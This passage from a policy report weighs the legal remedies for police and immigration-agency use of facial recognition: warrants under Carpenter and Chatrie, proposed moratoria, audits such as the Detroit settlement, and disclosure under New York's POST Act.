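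Mullin also said that the department had recognized people at Delaney Hall who had been at earlier protests in Oregon. Some of them may have been suspects in both places, but attending two protests is not an offense. To make the connection, the department must have kept some record from the Oregon protests.

Lyons's phrase "directly supporting" could also be used to justify searching a whole crowd. If a drone filmed 500 people and one of them threw a bottle, investigators could search for that person's face alone. They could also search all 500 faces for people who had supported the thrower, and say that the whole search concerned a crime. Even with no errors, the government would then have the names of 499 people who threw nothing. Lyons wrote that information about people whom ICE doesn't arrest becomes an official government record, so the names could remain on file after the suspicion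 had gone.

Agents have not always followed even this loose limit. In January a DHS official told agents sent temporarily to Minneapolis to "capture all images, license plates, identifications" and other information on "agitators, protestors, etc.", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026). CNN reviewed the instruction, but NPR could not independently confirm it. In July EPIC and three legal observers sued over what they call a secret policy of keeping records on people who watch agents, EPIC's *Mother Jones* (2026) reports. The court has not yet evaluated that claim.

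A rule confined to suspected crimes would therefore answer Levinson-Waldman's objection only if it were much stricter than the one DHS describes. Agents would have to name a specific offense and suspect before searching, and they could not treat filming, insults or mere attendance as grounds for suspicion. They would also have to delete what they had collected on everyone else. She did not propose such a rule on KQED, but it follows fairly directly from the distinction she drew there.

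Even a rule that strict would have allowed the search in New York, because police suspected a particular man of an assault. The objection to that search is that officers got around their department's limit on which photos they could use, which a suspicion requirement would not prevent.

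## Warrants, moratoria, audits and disclosure

Critics of police face searches have proposed four main remedies: making police get a judge's approval first (a warrant), stop using the technology until stated conditions are met (a moratorium), submit to checks on how they use it (audits), or tell people about that use (disclosure). Levinson-Waldman has argued for warrants at length. No available statement by her supports a moratorium. Her views on audits and disclosure must be inferred, mainly from the complaint in her report with Dyson that police departments lack settled and consistent standards.

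### Warrants

To get a warrant, police must show probable cause and describe the target of the search precisely enough to prevent an open-ended one, a requirement called "particularity". They usually need a warrant only if their actions count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, and courts have often held that following someone in public does not count as one. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court let officers track a car with a hidden radio beeper because they could have followed it by eye.

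Levinson-Waldman wrote her 2017 article partly to get past that reasoning. She thought judges were already looking at the right things, but in an improvised way, so she gathered six factors into one test:

1. How long the surveillance lasts.
2. Whether technology has removed the practical barriers to watching many people, as shown by a much lower cost of tracking.
3. Whether police record the movements of a person or group.
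4. Whether police obtain information from inside a protected space such as a home.
5. Where relevant, whether the technology undermines core constitutional rights.
6. Where relevant, whether police add one surveillance technology to another.

The table applies these factors to three cases, and neither the cases nor the answers come from Levinson-Waldman. A detective compares a frame from a robbery video with driver's license photos, an immigration agent scans an observer's face with Mobile Fortify, and a city tracks a named person through live cameras on every corner.

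| Factor | Robbery photo | Street scan | Live tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One moment | Seconds | Days or longer |
| Lower cost | Yes | Yes | Yes, by far the most |
| Recorded movements | One place | One place and time, kept for 15 years | Every camera the person passes |
| Protected space | No | No, unless the agent is at someone's home | Not inside, but cameras show who enters |
| Core rights | Rarely | Yes, for an observer or protester | Yes, since it covers marches and places of worship |
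| Combined tools | Shop camera and license photos | Phone camera, location and immigration records | Many cameras, a watchlist and perhaps other databases |

Live tracking is a search on almost any reading. Running the robbery photo probably isn't, because only the lower cost clearly favors calling it a search, and the same is true of looking up a license plate. The street scan is the hard case because one scan of a passer-by looks much like the robbery photo, but DHS keeps the picture and the location, so ten scans of the same observer begin to look like a record of her movements. An agent could not easily follow a rule that required a warrant for the tenth scan but not the first.

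The Supreme Court moved toward her position the year after the article appeared. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. It reasoned that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody would do it. This is close to what Levinson-Waldman calls structural privacy, but the Court was quoting a 2012 opinion on GPS tracking, so the similarity is not evidence that she influenced the justices.

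The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, which was also about a robbery. Police in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google hand over location data for phones within 150 meters of a credit union. Google first gave them data on 19 unnamed users. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, whom Google identified. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed, but they left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

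*Chatrie* supports Levinson-Waldman's conclusion better than her method. She made duration a factor to weigh, while the majority held that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" police obtain. The majority also objected that a time limit would raise awkward questions, such as how often the clock would reset, and that objection applies to the tenth street scan too. The justices did share her worry about political activity, noting that police could use location data to see who had attended a protest march or political rally.

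A passage in the opinion could also defeat her argument about faces. The majority distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, whereas people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices. Like the beeper, street cameras record only public places. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, list using facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest among the open questions. They doubt that courts will adopt the public-roads distinction, since it would protect people inside a church or clinic but let police track everyone going in and out.

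Others are more confident. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) argues that the ruling probably protects people who walk on sidewalks "pervasively monitored by facial recognition cameras". The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson says in Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that cameras on every street corner create "the exact same problem" as geofence searches. Challenges to license plate readers may test this argument, since the readers also record mostly public roads. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) is already advising its members to use *Chatrie* against them.

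Opponents of a warrant rule can argue that a face is not private. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be "a mystery to the world". Fretty (2011), in *Face-Recognition Surveillance*, predicted that the legal dispute would instead be over whether people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their *identities* in public. A woman at a march shows her face to thousands of strangers, but few could find out her name, and none could look up her immigration file.

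This reply works better for some uses of facial recognition than for others. Ferguson (2021) distinguishes face surveillance, face identification and face tracking. *Carpenter* supports the reply for tracking, because the Court accepted that people have a privacy interest in the whole of their movements, even those in public. It gives much less support for a single identification. *Chatrie* doesn't help much there either, because the Court compared Google's location data to a personal journal that the user reasonably thinks of as his own, whereas the state itself took and stored the license photos in its gallery. The objection therefore mostly succeeds for the robbery photo.

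A warrant requirement would do little to prevent false matches. A detective with a clear video of a robbery could easily show probable cause that a crime had occurred and that a search might identify the robber, but after a judge signed the warrant, the software could still return the wrong man. The requirement would do more to protect people at protests, because an agent who wanted to identify an observer would have to name a crime.

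The justices left open what probable cause police need to search for everyone in an area, and much depends on the answer when police want to identify a crowd. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a strict view of geofence warrants, under which police need probable cause that everyone in the area committed the crime. Under a looser view, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at oral argument, everyone there need only be likely to be a suspect or a witness. In the earlier example of a bottle thrown from a filmed crowd of 500, the strict view would bar police from identifying everyone, but the looser view might allow it because nearly everyone nearby could have seen the throw.

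Levinson-Waldman thought limits set before and after a search could usually make a warrant for public surveillance specific enough. Where they couldn't, she thought the Constitution might forbid that use of surveillance altogether. She also warned courts that the "special needs" exception, which allows some searches without a warrant for purposes beyond ordinary crime-fighting, could grow broad enough to defeat the warrant requirement. DHS lawyers could well invoke the exception for immigration enforcement.

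Enforcement is another weakness. Courts usually remedy an illegal search by barring prosecutors from using the evidence, but they make an exception when police relied on a warrant in good faith. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), that exception will probably leave Chatrie's conviction in place. An observer whom the government puts on file but never charges has no trial at which to exclude evidence, so she would have to sue, as Fagan and Hilton did in Maine.

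### A moratorium

The calls for a moratorium come from other organizations. In *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), the Center for Democracy & Technology joined allies in asking Congress to halt police use of facial recognition. The article reported that members of both parties at a House hearing that July seemed to agree that the technology seriously threatened privacy and civil rights. In a comment to the federal government, the ACLU (2024) asked federal law enforcement agencies to stop using it and to prevent state and local governments from spending federal money on it. The ACLU said that dozens of other organizations had joined it in arguing that government agencies should not deploy the technology at all. If the Brennan Center signed such a request, its signature would show the institution's position but not that of each of its lawyers.

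In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Under the bill, an agency could use such a system only if Congress explicitly authorized it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

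That condition fits Levinson-Waldman's argument about cost better than an accuracy standard would. She objects that people lost their structural privacy without a vote, and the bill would require one. If a halt ended once algorithms were accurate enough, protesters would lose its protection. She could make this argument for the bill, but she has not done so.

A moratorium would prevent false matches and the identification of protesters, but only by the agencies it covers. A halt on federal use alone would stop Mobile Fortify, but it would not have helped Robert Williams or Trevis Williams, because city police arrested them.

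A complete halt would also stop useful searches. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes bans on facial recognition, stresses the technology's value to investigators and the accuracy of the best algorithms. The loss could be serious in a child exploitation case where a photo is the only lead. Supporters of a halt can cite Kinsey's point that nobody has measured the benefit, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the benefit is small, and a complete halt would make evidence harder to collect. An exception for closely monitored trials would be a sensible compromise.

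Supporters also doubt that milder rules would work. Fortune describes an investigation that found 15 police departments in 12 states had ignored their local standards and arrested people after a face search without other evidence. This is a good reason to distrust rules that leave the decision to the officer on the case. A moratorium is easier to check because any search breaks it, but officers could still ask an agency it doesn't cover to run the search, as a New York detective did with the fire department.

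### Audits and the Detroit settlement

An audit checks what an agency did against a standard. For face searches, three kinds of audit matter, and different people are suited to each:

| What to test | Who could test it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by demographic group | NIST or an independent laboratory, using the department's own algorithm, settings and typical probe images | Error rates that NIST's standard tests miss |
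| Search logs | An inspector general or outside auditor | Searches without a valid reason, or in forbidden galleries |
| Outcomes | The department with prosecutors and public defenders | How many searches led to arrests, dismissed cases or mistakes |

The log audit needs a fairly large sample. If officers misuse one search in a hundred, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen entries has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad search. With 300 entries, the chance rises to 95 percent. Even then, the auditor can recognize misuse only if officers must record the reason for each search and the case it belongs to.

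In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest with an agreement that combines an audit with other rules on facial recognition. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The agreement also provides for training on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of color, and for an audit of all cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

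The lineup rule would probably have prevented Williams's own arrest. Only the facial recognition search tied him to the shop, so the rule would have barred police from showing his photo to the security contractor. The rule would also have protected Trevis Williams if New York had adopted it.

The audit is useful but narrower. It can find past cases like Kimberlee Williams's, including those of people who don't know that a search led police to them. But because it starts from arrest warrants, it will miss searches that never led to one, which would include most searches of peaceful protesters. It may also miss cases in which officers left the search out of their paperwork, as Maryland police did when they sought a warrant for Williams.

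Audits also have to cover every unit with access and outside agencies that run searches as a favor. In the Trevis Williams case, an auditor who checked only the log of New York's official face-search unit would have found nothing wrong, because Williams's name came from another unit.

Privacy groups could fairly object that an audit tests only whether officers followed the rules. If DHS allowed agents to identify everyone at a march, 500 such searches would pass an audit as long as agents logged them properly. The logs would still be useful, because without them nobody outside the department would know about the searches, and lawmakers would have little to act on. But that benefit depends on someone being willing to change the rule.

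### Disclosure

People need different information depending on what they can do with it. The public needs to know which systems police use, under what rules and how often. Lawmakers also need contracts, test results and audit findings, some of them perhaps in confidence. Defendants need the details of the search in their case, including the probe image, any edits to it, the candidate list and the scores.

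New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020 with the Brennan Center's support, mostly serves the public. It requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses, and the department's inspector general to check compliance. This proved useful in the Trevis Williams case, where Legal Aid Society lawyers could compare detectives' conduct with a written policy and ask the inspector general to investigate. But the act doesn't require the City Council to approve a technology before police use it, and it gives an arrested person no right to learn that a face search led to the arrest.

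Defendants have to rely on other law. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the defense, and a candidate list with a stronger match to somebody else could count as such evidence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the system used to identify him, including its error rates. New York police had run that search too. Hu (2025), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, discusses the right to confront one's accusers among the constitutional questions that facial recognition raises. Still, a defendant can't challenge a search that the police report describes only as an investigative lead, so the officer who writes the report has to be the first to disclose it.

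Federal agencies could start by counting how often they use facial recognition. In 2024 a law enforcement subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, proposed that agencies report their use of the technology. According to Biometric Update's *US AI advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use*, the subcommittee's chair, Jane Bambauer, said that when people hear that an agency has facial recognition, some imagine constant tracking and others assume rare, limited use. Benji Hutchinson, a committee member who worked for the face recognition company ROC, thought that agencies could easily produce such reports but might find them harder to standardize, because police share data across several levels of government.

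New York police opposed the POST Act on the ground that it would help criminals and terrorists. That is a fair reason to withhold the location of a hidden camera, but a yearly total of searches would tell them almost nothing useful, and a defendant learns about a search only after police have found him. Disclosure may also discourage protest, which is a harder problem. A marcher who didn't know about face searches may stay home after reading that police ran 10,000 of them. Secrecy would not prevent this for long, since agents in Maine themselves told observers about their database. Disclosure is more likely to reassure people if the rules it reveals are strict.

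Levinson-Waldman's New Zealand fellowship dealt with social media, so it is an unlikely source of further proposals on face searches.

### Rival positions and the federal rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a ban on government use of facial recognition. EPIC urges police to stop using it immediately and doubts that federal regulation could remove much of the risk. The Policing Project also objects to uncontrolled use, but its *Regulating Police Use of Face Recognition Technology* gives lawmakers detailed guidance on regulation. Kinsey, who works there, argues that sound governance could make the technology serve both public safety and civil rights. ITIF puts more weight on the technology's benefits.

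Judging by her 2017 article, Levinson-Waldman's position is closest to the Policing Project's. A warrant is a condition for using a tool, and she expected police to be able to meet it in most cases. On continuous live tracking she may be closer to EPIC, because it would be hard to write a specific warrant for a system that scans everyone who walks past. But she wrote the article nine years ago, before Mobile Fortify existed, and may since have come to favor something stricter.

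No federal statute sets general rules for police face searches. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. These requirements should cover most face searches in public, but the memo let agencies waive them. DHS had dropped its own department-wide limits by then or did so soon after. The remaining rules are mostly agency policies, which officials can change without a vote.

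Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee have introduced a narrower bill than Jayapal's moratorium. It would confine DHS's mobile biometric apps to ports of entry, which would end street scans with Mobile Fortify but still let investigators search Clearview from a desk. An agent could still photograph a protester and send the picture to a colleague with access to Clearview. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.
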